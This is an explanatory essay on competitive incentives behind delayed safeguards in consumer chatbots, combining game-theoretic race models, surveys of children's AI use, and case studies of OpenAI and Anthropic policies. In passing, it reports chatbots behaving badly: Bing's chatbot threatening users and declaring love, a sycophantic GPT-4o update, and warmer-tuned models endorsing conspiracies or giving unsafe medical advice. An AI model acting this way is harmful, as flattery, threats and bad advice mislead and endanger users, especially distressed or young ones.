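# Why consumer AI spreads faster than its safeguards: incentives and coordination problems

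## Consumer AI, its sensitive uses and the basics of collective action

Consumer AI means AI products that the public uses directly: chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, companion apps that act as a friend or partner, and the assistants that companies build into phones and social networks. Most run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond in ordinary language to what the user types or says. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and people soon asked it questions they might otherwise have asked a doctor, a teacher or a friend.

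Some of these uses are sensitive, meaning that a bad answer can seriously hurt someone. They include health advice, emotional support and use by children. A safeguard is anything that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as a test before release, an age check, or a routine that directs a suicidal user to a crisis line. Safeguards have tended to lag behind sensitive uses, and this delay needs explaining even if consumer AI does more good than harm overall. Carelessness may be part of the explanation, but a collective action problem could produce the same delay without anyone being careless. In a collective action problem, which economists have long studied, every party acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together.

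### How many people use it, and for what

ChatGPT grew from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months, according to an interview with Adam Fry of OpenAI cited in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Google announced in August that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). Some people use both, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Use also varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, puts the share of people using AI above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

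Sensitive uses of ChatGPT seem minor as a share of messages, but they involve many people. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* summarises a study by OpenAI's researchers, which found that about 10% of messages ask for tutoring or teaching. The same study put relationships, feelings and personal reflection at 1.9% of conversations, a share the researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* cites OpenAI data in which health accounts for a little over 5% of messages. It also reports that about a quarter of ChatGPT's then 800 million weekly users, or some 200 million people, asked about health in a given week, and that more than 40 million asked every day.

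Company data are much less informative about children. OpenAI publishes a breakdown of messages by age in *Signals individual data* (2026), but only for users who have stated their age. Surveys fill some of the gap. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it daily. Among the users, 85% had used it for schoolwork, 57% for information or advice about their health or body, 49% for advice on decisions about their future, and 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems. Of all the children surveyed, roughly three quarters had used AI for schoolwork, half for health and a third for feelings.

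Surveys differ widely on how many young people use chatbots for emotional support. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 12% of American teenagers said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds said they used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Wording probably explains much of the gap. A pupil who asks ChatGPT the night before a test whether everything will be OK fits the JED question but might well answer no to Pew's.

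These surveys already show signs that use has spread faster than safeguards. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, according to NPR, but 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey had used a chatbot. In the same survey, 44% of the children said no parent had ever talked with them about using AI safely.

### Externalities, public goods and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Suppose that a companion app could add a good crisis response for $2 million, and that this would prevent $5 million of harm. Of that harm, $4 million would fall on users' families and on hospitals, and only $1 million on the company, through lost customers and legal claims. The company would be spending $2 million to save itself $1 million. It leaves the crisis response out, although adding it would have left everyone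 together $3 million better off. (These numbers, and those in the examples below, are invented.)

Another problem is that a company cannot keep the benefits of some safeguards to itself. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. An openly published set of tests for how chatbots respond to users in distress would be an example. Suppose the tests cost $6 million to develop and are worth $3 million to each of four companies. Together the companies would gain $12 million for $6 million, but none would pay $6 million alone to gain $3 million. They could split the cost at $1.5 million each, but each company would do better still if the other three paid and it downloaded the tests for free. Economists call this free riding, and if all four companies try it, nobody develops the tests.

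### Two games that need different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, helps identify which remedies could work. Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built a chatbot for emotional support. Each can spend six months testing it or release it now. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

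In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In consumer AI, the firm that releases first has a first-mover advantage because it wins customers and keeps them.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. Releasing is one point better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had tested.

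In an assurance game, each party will hold back if and only if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose parents and schools judge two firms' chatbots together, so that a scandal at one firm drives customers away from both. A shared reputation for safety may then be worth more to each firm than a head start.

| Assurance game | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
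| **A releases now** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3s and the 4s have swapped places, but A's best move now depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Testing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two firms that trust each other can both test, with neither having a reason to switch, but without that trust both will release, even though both would be better off if both tested.

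The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for testing and 2 + 2*p* for releasing. Releasing is one point better at every value of *p*, so even complete trust that the rival will test doesn't make testing the better choice. The payoffs have to change. With a penalty of 2 points for releasing an untested product, A would get 2 by releasing and 3 by testing if its rival tests, and 0 by releasing and 1 by testing if its rival releases. Any penalty above 1 point would also make testing the better choice, as would a reward above 1 point for testing.

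In the assurance game, the firms need a reason to believe each other, but the payoffs can stay as they are. A promise to test is weak evidence, because a firm that secretly plans to release would make the same promise. It still prefers its rival to test, since it then gets 3 rather than 2. A credible signal is one that would hurt a firm planning to release, such as giving an outside auditor the power to block the launch.

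Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game is worse than the reverse. Pledges and signals achieve nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, whereas a large enough penalty would make both firms test in either game, though some of the enforcement would be unnecessary in an assurance game. Real firms, however, meet again with every new product. A firm that expects its rival to answer one early release with another has a reason to hold back that the first table leaves out, and over many rounds a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. Users can face similar problems among themselves when each adopts a product mainly because classmates or colleagues have.

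### Why the market may supply too few safeguards

Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI developers, arguing that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. Their example of harm to outsiders is fake intimate imagery, where the victims suffer psychologically and socially but the developer of the image tool does not. Sensitive uses of chatbots seem to fit the description at least as well. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong health advice to a million people, the harm is so diffuse that hardly anyone loses enough to complain. Dependence is a delayed harm that nobody could notice on the first day of use. In the Common Sense Media survey, 28% of the children who use AI for homework every day find it hard to start or finish homework without it.

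The harm is even harder to trace. The JED researchers found that pupils who turn to AI in emotional distress report worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts than other pupils. According to NPR, the researchers could not say whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed pupils are more likely to seek them out. If researchers with 5,500 questionnaires cannot yet tell which, a single family may well be unable to either, and a company is unlikely to pay for harm that nobody can attribute to it.

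Competition adds to the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, which is the situation in the first table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, with each expert seeing the others' reasons in between. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score. The experts also judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the parties best placed to prevent the harm are not the ones it will hit. The ratings show that concern about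 competition extends well beyond a few critics, but they are opinions, on a scale whose top level is a catastrophe with over a million deaths, so they are little evidence of how much harm a homework helper does.

It is unclear whether companies could solve the problem through voluntary restraint. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long run, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of these measures may still work well. But the review concentrates on dangers at the frontier of AI capability, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a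 good record there would reveal little about how chatbots affect a lonely twelve-year-old.

### The case for releasing early

There is a serious argument that wide, early release is the better policy, partly because waiting also harms people. According to eMarketer, OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a help where clinicians are scarce. Someone who cannot get an appointment may have no other source of advice. In the Common Sense Media survey, children who have trouble concentrating on school assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, against 45% of the others). These figures don't show whether AI helps them, but a delay would most affect the pupils who apparently want help most.

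The other part concerns knowledge, because tests before release miss some faults. Bengio and colleagues give two examples. Researchers who adjusted language models to sound warmer found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet the models scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable ones. In a medical setting, models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. If some faults show up only in real use, a developer that waits for proof of safety may wait a long time and learn little. Governments face a similar problem, since rules they write too early can entrench measures that do not work.

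Whether testing before release is worth the delay depends on how much good and harm the product does and how soon real use would expose its faults. Suppose a health chatbot does 10 units of good and 4 units of harm a month, and a three-month test would let its developer remove half the harm. Waiting gives up a net 6 units a month, or 18 in all, and then prevents 2 units of harm a month, so it takes nine months after the test to make up the loss. Releasing early is therefore better if real use would expose the fault and lead to a fix within a year, and testing first is better if that would take longer. This calculation also treats good and harm as interchangeable, which is hard to accept when the harm is a death, and it leaves out that the people who gain from early access may not be the people who get hurt.

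Developers learn from real use only about the failures that somebody notices and reports. Among children who had used chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that one had said or shown them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult. Developers could get much of the same information without a billion users at once by releasing a product in stages to a limited group that they watch closely, which would expose far fewer people. However, a firm in the first table that did this would still lose customers to a rival that skipped the stages.

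## When two rivals release too early: a model of the race

The payoffs in the two games above were assumed. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) derive them from how risky a product is, how much of the harm its maker pays for and how many customers a head start secures. Depending on these quantities, two rivals may face a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or no conflict. They may also have the opposite problem, in which both delay release because each hopes to learn from the other's.

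### How the model works

Two firms have each built an AI product, and neither knows whether its own is safe. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its product or holds it back for testing. A firm that waited decides in the second period whether to release. The only firm in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product, and all other amounts are multiples of that profit. An unsafe product does its harm in the period it is released. The firm then pays for some or all of the harm and withdraws the product.

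| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a firm's product is unsafe | 0.4 |
| *L* | Liability: what a firm with the whole market pays if its product is unsafe | 2 |
| δ | Weight of the second period compared with the first | 1 |
| β | Test accuracy: chance that testing exposes an unsafe product | 1 |
| ρ | Similarity of the two products' risks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.5 |
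| *k* | Market share that an early firm keeps when its rival arrives a period later | 0.6 to 0.95 |

If both firms release at the same time, each gets half the customers and half the profit or liability. If only one releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the customers, more than half, when the other arrives. The first-mover advantage is therefore *k* − ½.

Suppose that testing is perfect, so that a firm that waits never releases an unsafe product. The outcome then depends on two quantities. One is the payoff that a firm with the whole market expects in a single period from releasing an untested product:

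*Es* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*

If *Es* is positive, both firms release immediately, as they would if they decided together. A race can hurt the firms only if *Es* is negative. In the example it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a firm without a rival would test first. It would earn 0.6 over the two periods by waiting and 0.4 by releasing immediately.

The other quantity is the gain from going first:

*Ep* = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

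Here (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both products are safe, and *k* − ½ is the extra market share. The extra share matters only when both products are safe, because a rival with an unsafe product won't be in the market in the second period, and the firm then has all the customers whether it released early or late.

A firm that releases while its rival waits gains *Ep* and loses all of |*Es*|, the size of the expected first-period loss. If *Ep* is greater than |*Es*|, each firm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. If *Ep* is less than half of |*Es*|, both wait. In between, either outcome is possible, because a firm that releases alongside its rival has only half the customers and so loses only half as much in the first period. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by the fear of missing out.

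### A worked example

With the values in the table, there is a 48% chance that both products are safe, a 12% chance that only A's is, a 12% chance that only B's is, and a 28% chance that neither is. Suppose that *k* is 0.9, so that a firm that goes first keeps nine customers in ten. *Ep* is then 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192, just below the 0.2 that would make rushing the best choice in every case. Over both periods, the two firms expect the following (A's payoff comes first):

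| *k* = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.168, 0.352 |
| **A releases now** | 0.352, 0.168 | 0.26, 0.26 |

If both wait, A earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it has a 48% chance of half the market and a 12% chance of all of it, so its expected payoff is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. If A releases alone, it loses 0.2 in the first period and expects to earn 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.12 = 0.552 in the second, for a total of 0.352.

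This is an assurance game, since A does best by copying B. But waiting takes far more trust here than testing did in the previous section's assurance game, where A would test if it thought B more likely than not to do the same. A loses only 0.008 by releasing when B waits, but 0.092 by waiting when B releases. Waiting is better for A only if it is more than 92% sure that B will wait, so two firms that trust each other fairly well would still race.

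Small changes to the head start or to the similarity of the products produce different games:

| | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Both release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.6, ρ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.208 | 0.312 | 0.26 | Both wait |
| *k* = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.352 | 0.168 | 0.26 | Either both wait or both release |
| *k* = 0.95, ρ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.376 | 0.144 | 0.26 | Both release |
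| *k* = 0.9, ρ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Both release |

At *k* = 0.95 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival waits, a firm gets 0.376 by releasing and 0.36 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 0.26 by releasing and 0.144 by waiting. Both therefore release and get 0.26 each, although each would get 0.36 if both waited. At *k* = 0.6, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so competition does no harm. With the other values unchanged, both firms are certain to wait when *k* is below about 0.71 and certain to release when it is above about 0.92.

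Greater similarity can start a race even if the head start stays the same. At *k* = 0.9, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance that both products are safe from 48% to 60%, and *Ep* rises from 0.192 to 0.24. At ρ = 1, a firm whose product is safe can be certain that its rival's is safe too and will compete with it in the second period. A head start is worth most when the firm faces that competition. At *k* = 0.9, any similarity above about 0.58 makes rushing the best choice whatever the rival does.

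### What makes a head start valuable

Choi and colleagues do not estimate *k* for any real product, but they describe its sources, one of which is user data. People's questions, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its chatbot, which attracts more people, who supply more data. Unusual requests are especially useful because a developer can hardly anticipate them. This is a problem for sensitive uses, because the conversations that would expose a dangerous fault are also part of what a developer gains by releasing the chatbot before anyone has found that fault.

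Switching costs also protect the early firm. Users find it hard to give up an assistant that has adapted to their habits and preferences for one that has not. The effect is probably stronger for companion apps, where the shared history is much of what users value.

A company whose models are better at programming can also build its next version sooner. Choi and colleagues note that AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. But a company can use a model internally while still testing it for public release, so this advantage is a reason to be ahead in research, but a much weaker reason to release a chatbot to teenagers six months early.

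*k* may be well below 0.9. Choi and colleagues cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data give less of an advantage when rivals can get similar data or when a product soon stops improving with more of it. The user totals in the previous section also suggest a lower *k*, because ChatGPT came out before Gemini but has only about 55% of their combined total. If *k* were 0.55 in the example, both firms would wait. But Google could offer its chatbot to people who already used its other products, and a late entrant without that audience might have ended up with very few users. Companies also act on the advantage they expect, which may be larger than the one they get.

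High similarity seems more plausible, since many products run on the same few underlying models and can inherit the same faults. Competition may make products even more similar. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), platforms choose models from a common pool and users go to the platform that serves them best. In one example, two platforms pick different models, and users get an average quality of 0.85. When a third model that is good for everyone appears, both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because one group of users has lost the model that suited it best. The drop is small, but the platforms now share the same weaknesses, which means a higher ρ and a stronger reason to rush in the model of Choi and colleagues.

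### When each firm waits for the other

If tests were perfect, a firm would not need to learn from real use. When tests are imperfect, a firm can learn something from a rival's release that its own testing might miss, so it may prefer to let the rival take the risk. This is free riding again, and the public good is knowledge about the product's safety.

Suppose that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), that tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and that the head start is small, with *k* = 0.55. The other values stay the same.

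| β = 0.8, ρ = 1, *k* = 0.55 | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.156, 0.156 | 0.27, 0.13 |
| **A releases now** | 0.13, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If B waits, A gets 0.156 by waiting and 0.13 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0.27 by waiting and 0.20 by releasing. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but now waiting is the selfish choice. Both firms wait and get 0.156 each, although each would have got 0.20 if both had released.

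With these numbers the problem arises when tests catch between about 76% and 87% of unsafe products. Better tests make waiting the right choice for the firms jointly. If tests are somewhat worse, one firm releases and the other watches, which costs the pair nothing because a second release would teach them nothing new. (If they catch fewer than half, the model's assumptions about the second period no longer hold.)

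The size of the head start determines how competition can go wrong. Choi and colleagues consider the case where *L* and δ are both 1. If the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, a race to the bottom can occur when *k* is above 0.75, and too few early releases can occur when it is below. Each outcome arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. If the chance of an unsafe product exceeds about 73%, neither firm releases early, and neither would want to even if they could coordinate.

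"Too early" and "too little" here are judged by the firms' joint profit, and the public may fare better or worse than the firms. Suppose a safe product is worth as much to its users as to its maker, for a total of 2 per period. In the main example with perfect tests, the formulas imply that early release is better for society as long as an unsafe product does less than 3 units of harm. A race would then lower the firms' joint profit but benefit society as a whole. In the example where both firms hold back, the limit is about 4.7 units, and if the harm is greater, their reluctance to go first protects the public. The same paper derives a level of liability that would align the firms' joint interest with society's, but a race could still lead them to act against that joint interest.

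### Other models of the race

The idea that rivals might trade safety for speed long predates ChatGPT. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

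If nobody knows how capable any team is, *n* teams each choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both completely safe.

Enmity in the older model has much the same effect as the head start in the newer one, because both make losing worse. But a team in the older model wins everything or nothing, cannot learn from a rival's product and cannot withdraw its own. These assumptions fit a single decisive invention better than a market that two chatbots can share.

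Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts its precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds nearly the opposite, that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In this model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leader has got ahead of progress in safety. The results seem to differ because a team that chooses once can use what it knows about its rival only to decide how much risk to take, while a firm that chooses repeatedly can also respond if its rival abandons restraint.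 Companies that release a new version every few months look more like the firms that choose repeatedly.

Fudenberg and Koh also find three kinds of outcome, depending on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, and when it is high, an unrestrained race is no longer stable. But the risk that restrains the firms is a risk to their own profits. A homework helper that gradually weakens pupils' skills poses little risk to its maker, so the low-risk case applies, in which both firms race.

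Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up the longer no disaster occurs, because some sectors may be unable to give up the technology if it proves harmful. Their example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and that half the sectors that had adopted the technology would then be unable to abandon it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, since a more capable technology also does more damage. They acknowledge that the parameters are very uncertain, so these figures can't be used to set a timetable for adopting chatbots.

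Companies adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt uses in the wrong order. A use that badly harms other people but does little harm to the company can come early, when it should come last. Sensitive uses of consumer AI could well be like this.

Much of the difference between the two papers comes from their assumptions about learning while a firm waits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology, so waiting doesn't slow learning. Choi and colleagues assume that when tests are poor, firms learn most by releasing the product. The previous section described faults that appeared only in real use, and these favour the second assumption, at least for some products.

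### How far the assumptions hold

In the model of Choi and colleagues, everyone knows by the end of the first period whether a released product is safe. Harm from consumer AI can take much longer to appear, so companies may never pay for it. Suppose the firms in the main example expect to pay only half of what the law would charge them if the harm were plain. Then *L* falls from 2 to 1, and *Es* rises from −0.2 to 0.2. Each firm would now release at once even if it had no rival. An agreement to wait would not help, because neither firm would want one. Some early releases that look like the result of a race may therefore come from indifference to harm that the companies don't expect to pay for.

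The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. A company can switch off a companion app in a day, though its users may take the loss badly. Other uses are harder to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary education, which may be impossible to reverse even after they have clearly harmed learning. If there were a 50% chance that the harm continued into the second period, and the firm had to pay for it, its expected liability from releasing alone would rise from 0.8 to 1.2. Releasing ahead of a waiting rival would then be a mistake even for a firm that could keep the entire market. If the firm did not expect to pay for the continuing harm, it would decide as before, and the public would suffer more.

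The fear of missing out depends on the less obvious assumption that a firm with half the customers pays half the liability. This is reasonable for compensation to individual users, but less so for a scandal, which might do a company the same damage whether it has 50 million users or 100 million. If each firm in the main example bore the full liability of 2 for an unsafe product whatever its market share, releasing alongside the rival would yield −0.14 and waiting would yield 0.168, so the rival's release would no longer be a reason to follow.

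Real markets have more than two firms, and they are not equal. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra labs make each lab race harder, provided that the total danger does not depend on the number of labs. Gan's paper is about the most advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe. In its main scenario, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months if they race and calculates that a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one lab kept to the limit, the others would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost. These figures depend on the scenario and have little bearing on companion apps, but restraint by one company would probably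 be weak there too, since customers can go to any of its rivals.

A bigger market doesn't necessarily make firms more careful either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, a choice that Choi and colleagues leave out. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Above a certain market size, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

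Inequality between rivals may matter as much as their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step or an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. Unsafe steps also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people took the unsafe step.

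The rival's last move mattered more. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their rival had chosen it, much as the fear of missing out would predict. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned either of these analyses in advance, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from company boards. Still, if companies behave the same way, the one that is behind is the most likely to release too early, which a model with two equal firms cannot show.

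## How developers have acted under competition

Google researchers published the paper underlying today's language models in 2017, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google still had no successful consumer product based on that work. Google's leaders saw ChatGPT's success as a grave failure of their own, according to *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI?* (Dash, 2026), an opinion piece sharply critical of the industry. In February 2023, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. That same month, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

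Both launches seem to fit the fear of missing out in the previous section's model. ChatGPT's release is harder to explain that way. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes it as a "slapdash demonstration", and Dash adds that OpenAI's leaders did not expect a hit. If so, they were unlikely to be chasing a first-mover advantage. OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT only in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of the product, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues could not see why usage mattered.

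In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group founded by Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. No major AI company complied. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time, according to CBS News. The letter's failure is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with companies simply wanting to build the technology.

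### Code Orange

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend.

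In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that users were not connecting with the safer version. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's internal chat are the source for the message. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If the employees' account is right, it is unusually direct evidence that a senior manager at a leading company saw a safer chatbot losing its appeal and linked this to rivals.

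This is not evidence that OpenAI removed a safeguard to gain 5% more daily users, which a company can also do by making its product more useful. In the same month, OpenAI updated the model to recognise distress more reliably, and it was also introducing break reminders and alerts for parents. The pressure in this case was on how the chatbot behaved. The race model leaves that out because its firms choose only when to release, but a firm could finish every planned test and still face pressure to make its chatbot more agreeable.

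### The plan for adult conversations

OpenAI dealt with emotional attachment to chatbots before it had its own. In 2020 its researchers examined Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Many users had fallen in love with their companions, and some said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. Some employees thought the arrangement too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they want. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

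In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT itself. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, replied in a newspaper article that competition was pushing companies to sacrifice safety, according to *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough*, a summary by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. Adler may be right, but between 2021 and 2025 OpenAI came to face strong rivals and also gained hundreds of millions of users, and either change could explain the reversal.

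OpenAI planned to release the feature in December 2025, moved the release to the first quarter of 2026, and in March 2026 put it on hold indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The company's stated reason was that it first wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment, as The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports. It also wanted to concentrate on productivity tools and drop "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The other explanations come from a Financial Times investigation that relied at least partly on unnamed people. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises them:

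- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- Some employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission.
- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out.
- OpenAI's system for estimating age misjudged about one user in ten.

The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the check could have let about 12 million of them into Adult Mode. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan.

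Competition seems to have worked against the release as well as for it. Engadget reports that OpenAI's investors were especially worried after Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had generated fake nude images. The rival's scandal apparently made them more cautious, as one would expect if AI companies partly share a reputation. OpenAI also wanted its engineers to work on products that mattered more in its contest with other companies. But if the upside really was small, OpenAI lost little by holding the release back, so the case is weak evidence that it would also hold back a product central to its growth.

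### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has written its concern about rivals into a formal policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and the company deals with other harms elsewhere. The policy is evidence about competitive pressure, but not about how well Claude treats a distressed teenager. The same is true of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework.

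In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to adding stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pausing if it could not have them ready in time. In version 3, which took effect in February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for more distant levels of capability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that protection against theft by hostile states, once a company commitment, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It added a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

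Another addition is a set of commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
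| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

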